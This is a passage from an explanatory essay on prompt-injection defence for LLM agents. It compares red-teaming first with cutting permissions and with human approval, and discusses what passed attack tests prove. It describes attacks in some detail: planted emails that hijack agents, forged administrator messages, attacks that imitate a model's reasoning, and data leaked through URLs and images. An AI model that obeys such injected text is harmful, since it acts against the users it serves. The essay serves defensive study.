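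In the example OpenAI published, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, treats its contents as authoritative and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. It never writes the out-of-office reply. OpenAI says its attacker can steer the agent through harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that some of its strategies had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

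A successful attack leads to two kinds of repair. OpenAI retrains the agent against the attacker, giving priority to the attacks that currently work, and had already released one such model to all Atlas users when it published the post. It also uses the attack traces to find weaknesses outside the model, which it addresses by changing its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context or the safeguards in the surrounding system. When OpenAI sees real attackers using a new technique, it can add that technique to the same process. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that, after the update, the agent caught the resignation email and asked the user how to proceed.

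The resignation email shows that the loop can close a hole, but OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how many holes are left. The loop also came after other defences. OpenAI had been building them since long before Atlas launched, and the agent already asked for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as making purchases and sending emails. Atlas is therefore better evidence that testing can keep improving a defended product than that teams should start with testing.

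### GPT-Red: training attacker and defender together

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger version of the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is the company's announcement, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, give the technical account. The main change is self-play: the attacker trains against a group of defender models that are training at the same time. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. A single round, with an invented mailbox task, might go like this:

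1. The training software picks a task and a defender. Here the defender has to answer the messages in a mailbox.
2. The software picks a place where hostile text could plausibly arrive, such as the body of one email. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address, and usually shows it the user's latest message.
3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender and revises it, within a limited number of queries.
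4. The attacker submits a final version. Ordinary code and a judging model check that it stays within the rules, and an attack that breaks them earns nothing.
5. The software puts a valid attack into the email, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was meant to achieve. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task.
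7. Training adjusts both models.

The second half of the defender's reward matters because, without it, a defender could become immune to injection by refusing to open the mailbox, which would make it useless. OpenAI also tests separately for lost usefulness and reports that the robustness training left the model's normal capabilities intact.

The rules in step 4 come from the environment's threat model, which specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a small set of ordinary files. It may not change privileged files, such as the one that holds a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. It might control part of a web page but not the search tool that fetched the page. Without such limits, the attacker could collect rewards by editing things no outsider could reach, and OpenAI would learn nothing about real attackers from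 its successes.

OpenAI makes most of these environments from tasks it already uses to train its models: browsing, reading email and calendars, calling a developer's functions, and coding. The number of environments therefore grows as the models learn new kinds of work. In some environments, the attack has to be an image, such as an altered receipt.

Early experiments with a single defender went badly because the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe for each model's particular weakness.

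The attacker's style also changed during training. At first it wrote crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it imitated the defender's written reasoning, and the defender treated the planted reasoning as its own. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding with their classifiers that a passage's style can outweigh its role label. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

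### What the figures count

The best-known result compares GPT-Red with people. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. These are percentages of scenarios, so they do not mean that 84 of every 100 messages worked. (The technical paper describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success rates.)

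Self-play does not explain all of the gap. GPT-5.5 without any attack training did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could try drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since a person may think of a scenario or a class of attack that it never tries. This test supplied the scenarios, so it did not measure the ability to come up with them.

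A second test used a live system. Andon Labs, a company that builds businesses run by AI, had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office, with an agent called Vendy to run it. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and places orders. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three against the real agent. The successful attack included forged details that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator, like the note from "management" in the phone-case email.

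The attack achieved all three of its goals, but it was tested on only one agent, so the result doesn't establish a success rate. It does show that an attack can carry over from a simulation to a deployed application. It also exposed a limit that gave little protection. The lowest price the system allowed was 50 cents, and the attack made it possible to buy a $100 item at that price. A developer could have spotted the problem by reviewing the pricing rules, but it is harder to overlook after such a purchase.

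The other figures measure how well OpenAI's newer models resist attacks. According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That rate is an average over all attempts in environments not used in training. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has newer results and an outside test by Gray Swan, which builds red-teaming tools.

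| Model | Attacks | Success rate | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct | 0.05% | Attempts | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | 3.77% | Attempts | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated, direct | 0.01% | Attempts | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated, indirect | 0.21% | Attempts | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect | 27.0% | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | OpenAI |
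| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, indirect | 8.5% | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | OpenAI |

The indirect rows matter most for the shop's mailbox assistant. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the indirect rate fell by a factor of about 18 on OpenAI's test and about three on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's benchmark is a curated set of 1,810 attacks, and the attacker gets fifteen tries.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October result for GPT-6 Sol, equivalent to a failure rate of 2.87%. If OpenAI ran the same test on both models, that is nearly fourteen times Astra's rate.

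GPT-5.6 also did much worse on attacks that OpenAI had selected for strength. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. On these and other held-out sets, the model's resistance rose above 50% and reached 89% at best. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors, but the failure rate is still far above 0.05% because OpenAI counted different attacks.

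### A hundred products at Microsoft

OpenAI's evidence comes from attacking its own models. Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, attacks finished products that other teams have built. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., January 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations.

They advise testers to start with the damage and work backwards. The shop's testers would list the outcomes they fear, such as an inflated refund or a leaked address, and then look for every route to each. This saves the effort they would waste by working through a catalogue of attack techniques. For example, a small model may be unable to read base64, so there is little point in testing it with attacks encoded that way.

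Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, or better. Academic researchers have developed methods that compute an optimal hostile input from a model's internals, but these are expensive and need access that most commercial systems do not give. Microsoft's testers often did better by writing prompts by hand and combining several weaknesses. In one operation, they used injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions, used a second injection to make the application generate a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private data. No single step was remarkable, so a team that tested each component separately could easily have missed the route.

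Another operation found a flaw unrelated to language. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, so a malicious video file could make the application contact internal systems on the attacker's behalf. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. This is good evidence that builders don't know which failures matter. A team could spend its ten days separating instructions from data, do it flawlessly and still ship the old FFmpeg. But an ordinary check for outdated software would also have found the flaw, and would have cost less than a red team.

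Microsoft uses automation for breadth through its open-source framework, PyRIT, which can generate variants of an attack, run multi-step strategies and score the replies. Repeating attacks at scale also helps testers estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues have people decide which risks matter and design attacks on whole systems. GPT-Red's results are consistent with this division of labour, since OpenAI's staff chose Vendy as a target and wrote the three goals.

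These lessons come from experience and case studies, without success rates or a comparison group of products whose teams built defences first. The red team also sees design as a large part of the solution. It tells developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, which is the premise of both separation and cutting permissions. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect layered defences and "secure-first design" to largely contain prompt injection, as they did the buffer overflow, an old memory flaw.

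### "Penetrate and patch"

Security engineers scornfully call finding holes and closing them one at a time "penetrate-and-patch". Gary McGraw called on developers to scrap the practice in the title of a 1998 article, and Marcus Ranum put it on his 2005 list of the six dumbest ideas in computer security. Ranum observed that if it worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs by then. Developers can repair only the holes they hear about, a hurried repair may treat the symptom or open a new hole, and no number of repairs will fix a bad design.

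The criticism applies with some force to language models. OpenAI likens prompt injection to online scams, which also never go away. The Decoder objects that scams exploit human inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how models process text, and that the maker should fix it. Critics can also point to OpenAI's own record. The company trained several successive models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, but the finished GPT-Red still found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI acknowledges that scaling up self-play exposed new threats to existing models.

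The best reply is that retraining makes a model better at resisting attacks it has never seen, whereas a conventional patch fixes a particular line of code. The evidence is that when OpenAI trained a model on thousands of varied attacks, success rates also fell on held-out environments. Bullwinkel and colleagues add an economic argument that, because no system is completely secure, the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it earns. They recommend repeated cycles of breaking and fixing, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models, because a fix can introduce a new risk. The strength of this argument depends on what the application protects, since an attacker hoping for a £400 refund will give up much sooner than one looking for a bank's customer records.

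The history of SQL injection is another reason to doubt that the old criticism rules out attacking first. Better defaults came after years of attacks there too, and programmers made the mistake of answering each attack with another filter. The criticism therefore applies mostly to how they patched, and a team can accept it and still begin by attacking its system.

Suppose a forged delivery note gets a £400 refund out of the shop's assistant. The developers could add the note's wording to a list of banned phrases, but the next attacker would rephrase it. They could instead treat the delivery-note field as untrusted everywhere, or cap every refund in code. All three fixes address the same finding, but only the first is penetrate-and-patch in Ranum's sense.

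### Teams that cannot train a model

The shop does not have GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal so that attackers can't use its malicious skills. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The shop also cannot retrain the model it rents or, in many cases, read its full reasoning. Without these capabilities, it cannot run much of the Atlas loop.

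What remains is still useful, because OpenAI's experiments suggest that much of an attacker's strength comes from being able to try an attack, see the result and revise it. GPT-5.5 improved substantially in the competition scenarios when it could query the target, with no extra training. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker with a fixed number of queries broke more cases when it learned from each query before making the next than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

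A small team can reproduce this setup with a copy of its own application connected to a dummy payment account, a public model to propose attacks, and a log of every tool call to feed back to the attacking model. PyRIT provides some of the necessary software.

Training an attacker model still helps on hard targets. OpenAI set GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept going. An outside team may also find that a public model refuses to write attacks, even for an application's owner. OpenAI can avoid this problem, and in some of these experiments it used an internal model trained only to be helpful. The shop's home-made attacker would therefore miss things that a determined professional would find. Microsoft says most real attackers prefer simple methods, so it is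 still worth spending a day or two to catch the easy failures.

OpenAI can train its model on a successful attack, but the shop has no training access. It can rewrite its instructions, which may help a little, or change its code, data paths and permissions. So for most application teams, starting with attacks means using them to decide which boundary to build or which permission to remove. Testing-first then differs from the other two positions only in how the team spends its first few days, and its advantage depends on whether the testing finds something the developers would not have guessed.

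Attacking the system first may turn up nothing. Willison describes an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security rules in its prompt. People made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from it, and none succeeded. He takes this as a sign that the labs' training is working, but he still advises against deploying an application in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. If the shop's developers also found nothing, they would reach the third day without knowing what to fix, and the refund code would still pay out £400 on the model's instruction.

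## The case for cutting permissions before anything else

The shop's developers could stop the £400 refund on the first morning by deleting the refund tool, without finding an attack that works or knowing why it works. People who put permissions first assume that some injection will succeed whatever the team does to its prompts and model, so they start by limiting what it could do. For a model that calls tools, David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

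OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies' security staff, defines two measures for this. An agent's blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision. The support assistant can pay a refund of any size and send one customer's address to another before Priya sees anything. Without the refund tool, the worst it can do is disclose the address.

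CaMeL needs correct labels and Progent needs correct rules to prevent outside text from making the assistant misuse its tools. Removing a tool requires neither, because no email can make the assistant call a tool it doesn't have. But removing a refund tool also stops the assistant from issuing legitimate refunds, so the case for cutting permissions first depends on which abilities the application can do without.

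### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending them private data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this had happened, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Such routes can therefore be blocked quickly once they are found, but the vendors may not have found all of them.

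The support assistant has all three abilities. It reads order records, takes in emails and delivery notes that strangers wrote, and sends replies. Data can also leave through Priya's screen if it loads images from a draft.

The shop can't give up untrusted content, because reading customers' emails is the assistant's job. Of the three, Willison considers the route by which data can leave by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. The shop would lose almost nothing by turning off remote images on Priya's screen. Willison describes the same weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, where an agent could email its own user without approval, and images in the message could leak data when the user opened it.

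Replies are harder to restrict. A common measure is to let an agent write only to approved recipients, but that wouldn't help here because the person who wrote the forged note is the customer waiting for an answer. The shop would do better to limit the private data the assistant can reach, by making the lookup tool return only orders placed from the sender's own address. If the note then asked for another customer's address, the assistant couldn't find it. But if Tom had ordered the kettle from his home account and complained from his work account, the assistant couldn't find his order either, and Priya would have to handle his email herself.

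### Meta's Rule of Two

These cuts leave the £400 refund untouched, since it involves money and not private data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, accepts that the trifecta covers only data theft. He welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which widens the last ability to include changing things. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

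- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work alone. Someone has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that summarises a user's inbox and sends replies. The support assistant is a close relative, and the shop has three ways to comply:

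| Property given up | What the assistant would do | What the shop would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Handle messages only from staff and trusted suppliers | The product itself, since customers are strangers |
| B | Answer general questions about returns and delivery | Order lookups and refunds |
| C | Read emails, look up orders and draft replies | Unattended work, because Priya must send and pay |

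Only the version that gives up C still deals with Tom's kettle. Priya would save the time she spends reading and looking things up, but would have to make the final decision on each message.

The rule applies to a session, and a new session starts with an empty context. An agent may also change its properties during a session if the change blocks the attack's path. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The shop could more simply start a new session for each email, so that the forged note never shares a context with Tom's complaint.

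Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B can change things only in a sandbox or somewhere else isolated from production. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on how developers interpret "sensitive". A developer who took B to mean private data might let a bot that only issues refunds run unattended. On Ayzenberg's reading, the payment system counts as sensitive, so the bot has all three properties and needs supervision.

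### Only what the sender could do

The Rule of Two switches whole abilities on or off, while David C's December 2025 advice for the NCSC allows finer restrictions. He considers the model an "inherently confusable deputy", so he wants developers to rely more on deterministic limits in ordinary code than on keeping hostile text away from the model. He bases the strictness of those limits on an idea from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's.

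The shop's website already defines what a customer can do. A customer who logs in can see his own orders and ask for a refund, but he can't give himself £400 or read someone else's address. The assistant should have the same permissions while it handles his email. If the website automatically refunds damaged items under £20, the assistant can refund the £12 phone case without adding any risk the shop hasn't already accepted. Tom's £38 kettle is over that limit, so his refund request would go to Priya.

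This works less well when one prompt contains text from several people. If a courier's note appears beside the customer's complaint, the cautious choice is to let the assistant do only what both of them are allowed to do, which may be nothing. Priya's request to deal with all the new messages would need a separate run for each customer.

David C also recommends logging tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal him early. Tight limits make these logs more informative, because when an assistant can see only the sender's orders, a request for someone else's is unlikely to be innocent. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, he says, it may not be a good use for an LLM. The shop can survive some undeserved £12 refunds, but a firm that releases large payments on the strength of incoming emails may not survive its losses.

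### Controls for a human clerk

OpenAI bases similar advice on how attacks have changed. Its March 2026 post, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. One example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, reads like a colleague's routine follow-up about restructuring materials. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. To catch such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

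OpenAI therefore compares an agent with a human customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will claim a refund never arrived, and a few will make threats. The employer gives the worker rules, expects some deception to succeed anyway, and uses deterministic systems to cap refunds and flag possible phishing. OpenAI recommends asking which controls should apply to a human in the same position, then building them for the agent.

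The comparison fits the support assistant well, except for speed. A clerk with a limit of £50 per refund can lose only so much money in an afternoon, and might grow suspicious after the third odd request. The assistant can go through the whole mailbox in minutes, and a trick that works once may work on every message. The shop therefore needs a limit on total refunds per day as well as a limit per refund. Willison adds that an AI system, unlike a person, cannot be held accountable for abusing someone's trust.

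OpenAI combines the comparison with source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs both. The shop has at least three sources (the email, the attached photograph and the delivery note) and three sinks (refunds, replies and image loading), which makes at least nine routes. Removing one sink closes every route that leads to it, including any that the developers hadn't considered. Sinks are also easier to list than sources, because each is a tool or display feature that someone chose to add, while outside text can turn up in almost any field. Developers can still miss a sink, as image loading shows.

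### Safe Url and the gaps in fixed limits

Safe Url is OpenAI's control for one sink, the web address. An agent that opens a link sends the full address to the site's owner, and an attacker may persuade the agent to put private information in that address. OpenAI says the model usually refuses, and Safe Url handles the cases in which it complies.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check:

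1. An independent crawler builds an index of public web addresses, with no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent wants to load an address, software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it automatically, because a public address that predates the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
4. If it is missing, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before anything loads.

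OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

Willison has collected cases that support OpenAI's doubts about lists of approved domains. Salesforce's customer-management agent could load images only from approved domains, but one domain's registration had expired. Security researchers registered it and demonstrated that customer data would arrive in their server logs. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, one of which was Anthropic's own. An attacker could make the agent upload files to the attacker's account on that domain.

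A rule about exact addresses can have gaps too. Claude's web-reading tool could open only addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already read. The researcher Ayush Paul used those links to make Claude reveal a user's name one letter at a time through its choice of which page to open next. Anthropic then removed the exception for links. This rule and Claude Code's rule for `ping` both allowed more than their designers had realised. Fixing them meant changing a list or deleting an exception, which is a smaller job than making a model immune to persuasion. A team that had removed web access altogether would not have needed these fixes.

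### When a person has to approve

Meta's fallback for an agent with all three properties is human approval, and the shop would rely heavily on it if the assistant lost its refund tool. The best-known evidence on approval is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that checks each tool call, would have blocked 937 of those commands (89%).

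The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on larger decisions.

The study is good evidence that a long stream of technical approval prompts is a weak safeguard. It is weaker evidence about how people guard their own property, because the testers were not working on their own projects and approving the command could not damage anything. Anthropic also does not report what share of harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so the study does not measure resistance to injected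 instructions. A separate commissioned test examined that.

More importantly for the order of work, both reviewers compared in the study oversee an agent that keeps all its abilities. The automatic reviewer would still have let 116 dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but the missed 11% bothers him. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to harmful tools or data.

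People did much better in two smaller studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. For example, it read bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some volunteers saw a conventional prompt, and others saw the user's original restriction, the file's history and a plain statement of what the action would do.

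| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per coding session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 people | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | 20 people | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but one likely reason for the gap is that bad requests were common in the two smaller studies. A reviewer who has just seen a bad request is more likely to look for another. Priya might see one forged note among hundreds of honest complaints, which is closer to Anthropic's conditions.

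The information shown to reviewers also matters. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, an agent asks to send a file called report.csv to an approved auditor. The request looks routine, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows that the user had said must not be sent out. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Combining the same facts into one statement seemed to help further, though the estimate is compatible with no effect. The fuller display also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and reviewers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

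Reports from real users also support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents that damaged files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Letting people write standing rules did not solve the problem in Yan's study. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked about excessive actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions.

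For the shop, this suggests using Priya's attention sparingly. Code should reject any refund above the order price without asking her. If she has to decide on an exception, the prompt should read "Refund £400 on a phone case that cost £12?" instead of showing the raw tool call. Even then, her approval protects only the payment. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes the same limit for an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves sending a reply cannot undo the agent's reading of the case or stop a disclosure by another route.

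### What the product loses

The obvious objection is that a team can make any agent safe by making it useless. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that makes a similar trade-off, limiting web browsing to cached pages and turning off deep research and agent mode. OpenAI recommends the mode for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, and says it isn't meant for everyone. Willison likes the design, but points out that its existence implies the default settings lack robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI evidently thinks most customers would not accept losing these features.

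General-purpose agents lose the most when permissions are cut. Computer security has long applied the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its function requires. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is hard with an LLM because the model can compute so many kinds of function that it represents "all possible programs at once", and nobody can say in advance what access it will need. They still consider least privilege necessary, alongside defences that separate instructions from data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration. OpenAI's guide warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards unsupervised tools.

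The objection is weaker for the shop's assistant, which does one job. Blocking remote images and access to other customers' records would inconvenience almost nobody. Removing the refund tool would be a real sacrifice, and how much it matters depends on how many refunds Priya would have to make by hand. If most are for items under £20, keeping the tool with a £20 limit would preserve most of the benefit. The developers can count last month's refunds in a few minutes.

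Supporters can also present the cut as temporary. OpenAI's guide suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and adding capabilities as evidence grows that the limits work. A shop that launches with drafts only can restore automatic refunds later. It will then have to do the separation and testing work it postponed, but it will have launched on time and will know what customers write.

### Harm in the words themselves

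An LLM application can do some kinds of harm with only the permission to produce text. Meta says that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response, and OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service bot after customers got it to swear. Removing the bot's access to parcels would not have prevented this.

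The shop's drafts-only assistant has a less obvious version of the problem. The forged note could lead it to tell Priya that management had approved £400, and she might then make the payment herself. The assistant would have made no improper tool call, because Priya has the authority to pay. Showing her the original email beside the summary would help. So would the hard limit in the payment code, which should also apply to her ordinary refunds.

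In other applications, the product is the text itself. David C describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview. Even if the recruiter removed the tool's access to the web, email and its database, it would still return the wrong score.

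## What a passed attack test proves

Suppose the shop's developers send 300 malicious emails to a copy of the support assistant, and none of them produces an undeserved refund or another customer's address. A single success would have shown them a weakness to fix, but 300 failures are harder to interpret. The defence could be strong, or the developers could be poor attackers who tried much the same thing 300 times.

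A team that starts with testing will never know when to stop unless a passed test is some evidence that the defence works. Sceptics argue that a test can show only that a defence is bad.

### Twelve defences that had passed

The sceptics' best evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. Researchers typically evaluate such defences with static test sets, or with general-purpose attack programs that have small computing budgets and aren't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and used considerable computing power.

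Their attacks all follow the same loop: propose texts, score how close each came to the goal, keep the most promising, and use those to write the next ones. They ran the loop in four ways.

- Gradient-based attacks calculate from a model's internals which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red.
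- Search has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, using feedback from a second model.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Cases the automated attacks broke |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
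| RPO | Adds protective wording that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the response the user wanted | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
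| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The contrast with static testing is sharpest on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with its own fixed attacks. Those attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign.

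In a selected group of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together broke every scenario. The human result pools hundreds of people, so it shows that at least one of them could break each scenario, not that a typical attacker would. People may also no longer be better than automated attacks, since GPT-Red easily beat human testers in OpenAI's comparison.

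These results don't mean that 95 out of 100 hostile emails would get past Spotlighting, because the automated attackers had many tries at each case and sometimes received unusual help, such as a detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail and deliberately did not measure the effort required. They accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. All twelve defences depend on a model's behaviour at some point, so the results don't apply to a refund cap in ordinary code.

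The paper does undermine the inference that a defence is strong because it passed a static test. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, has similar results. On a set of questions about research papers, a defence called PISanitizer let through 1% of one fixed kind of attack and 5% of another, but 75% when the attacker could choose among rewriting strategies. For SecAlign++, a specially trained model, the rate rose from 1% to 24%. A detector called Attention Tracker let no attacks through, but it also reduced the system's score on harmless questions to zero.

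A defence can also pass without blocking any attacks. In one thirty-round run in *ACEA* (2026), an arena that pits attacking models against defended ones, a deliberately minimal defence scored 100% because the model refused every attack on its own. The shop's developers could detect this by also running their 300 emails with the new defence switched off.

Passing an adaptive test doesn't prove that a defence is secure either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around 13 defences for machine-learning classifiers, all of which their designers had already tried to test adaptively. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

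### What zero successes still allow

Statistics can put a number on that failure. Suppose every attempt has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding, and that no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians stop taking a value of *p* seriously once it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

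(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the shop's 300 failed emails, the upper bound is 1% per attempt. An attacker who sent 100 emails at that rate would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 63%.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
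| 30 | 10% | Above 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last row has the same number of attempts as the test in which an email agent did not leak its secret in 6,000 attacks. The bound covers only further attempts of the same kind. Willison (2026) says of that test that thousands of failed attacks do not rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. The bound can be far too low for other kinds of attack. For Spotlighting, someone who had computed a bound from AgentDojo's fixed attacks would have expected a success rate of a few per cent, but the search attack succeeded in more than 95% of cases.

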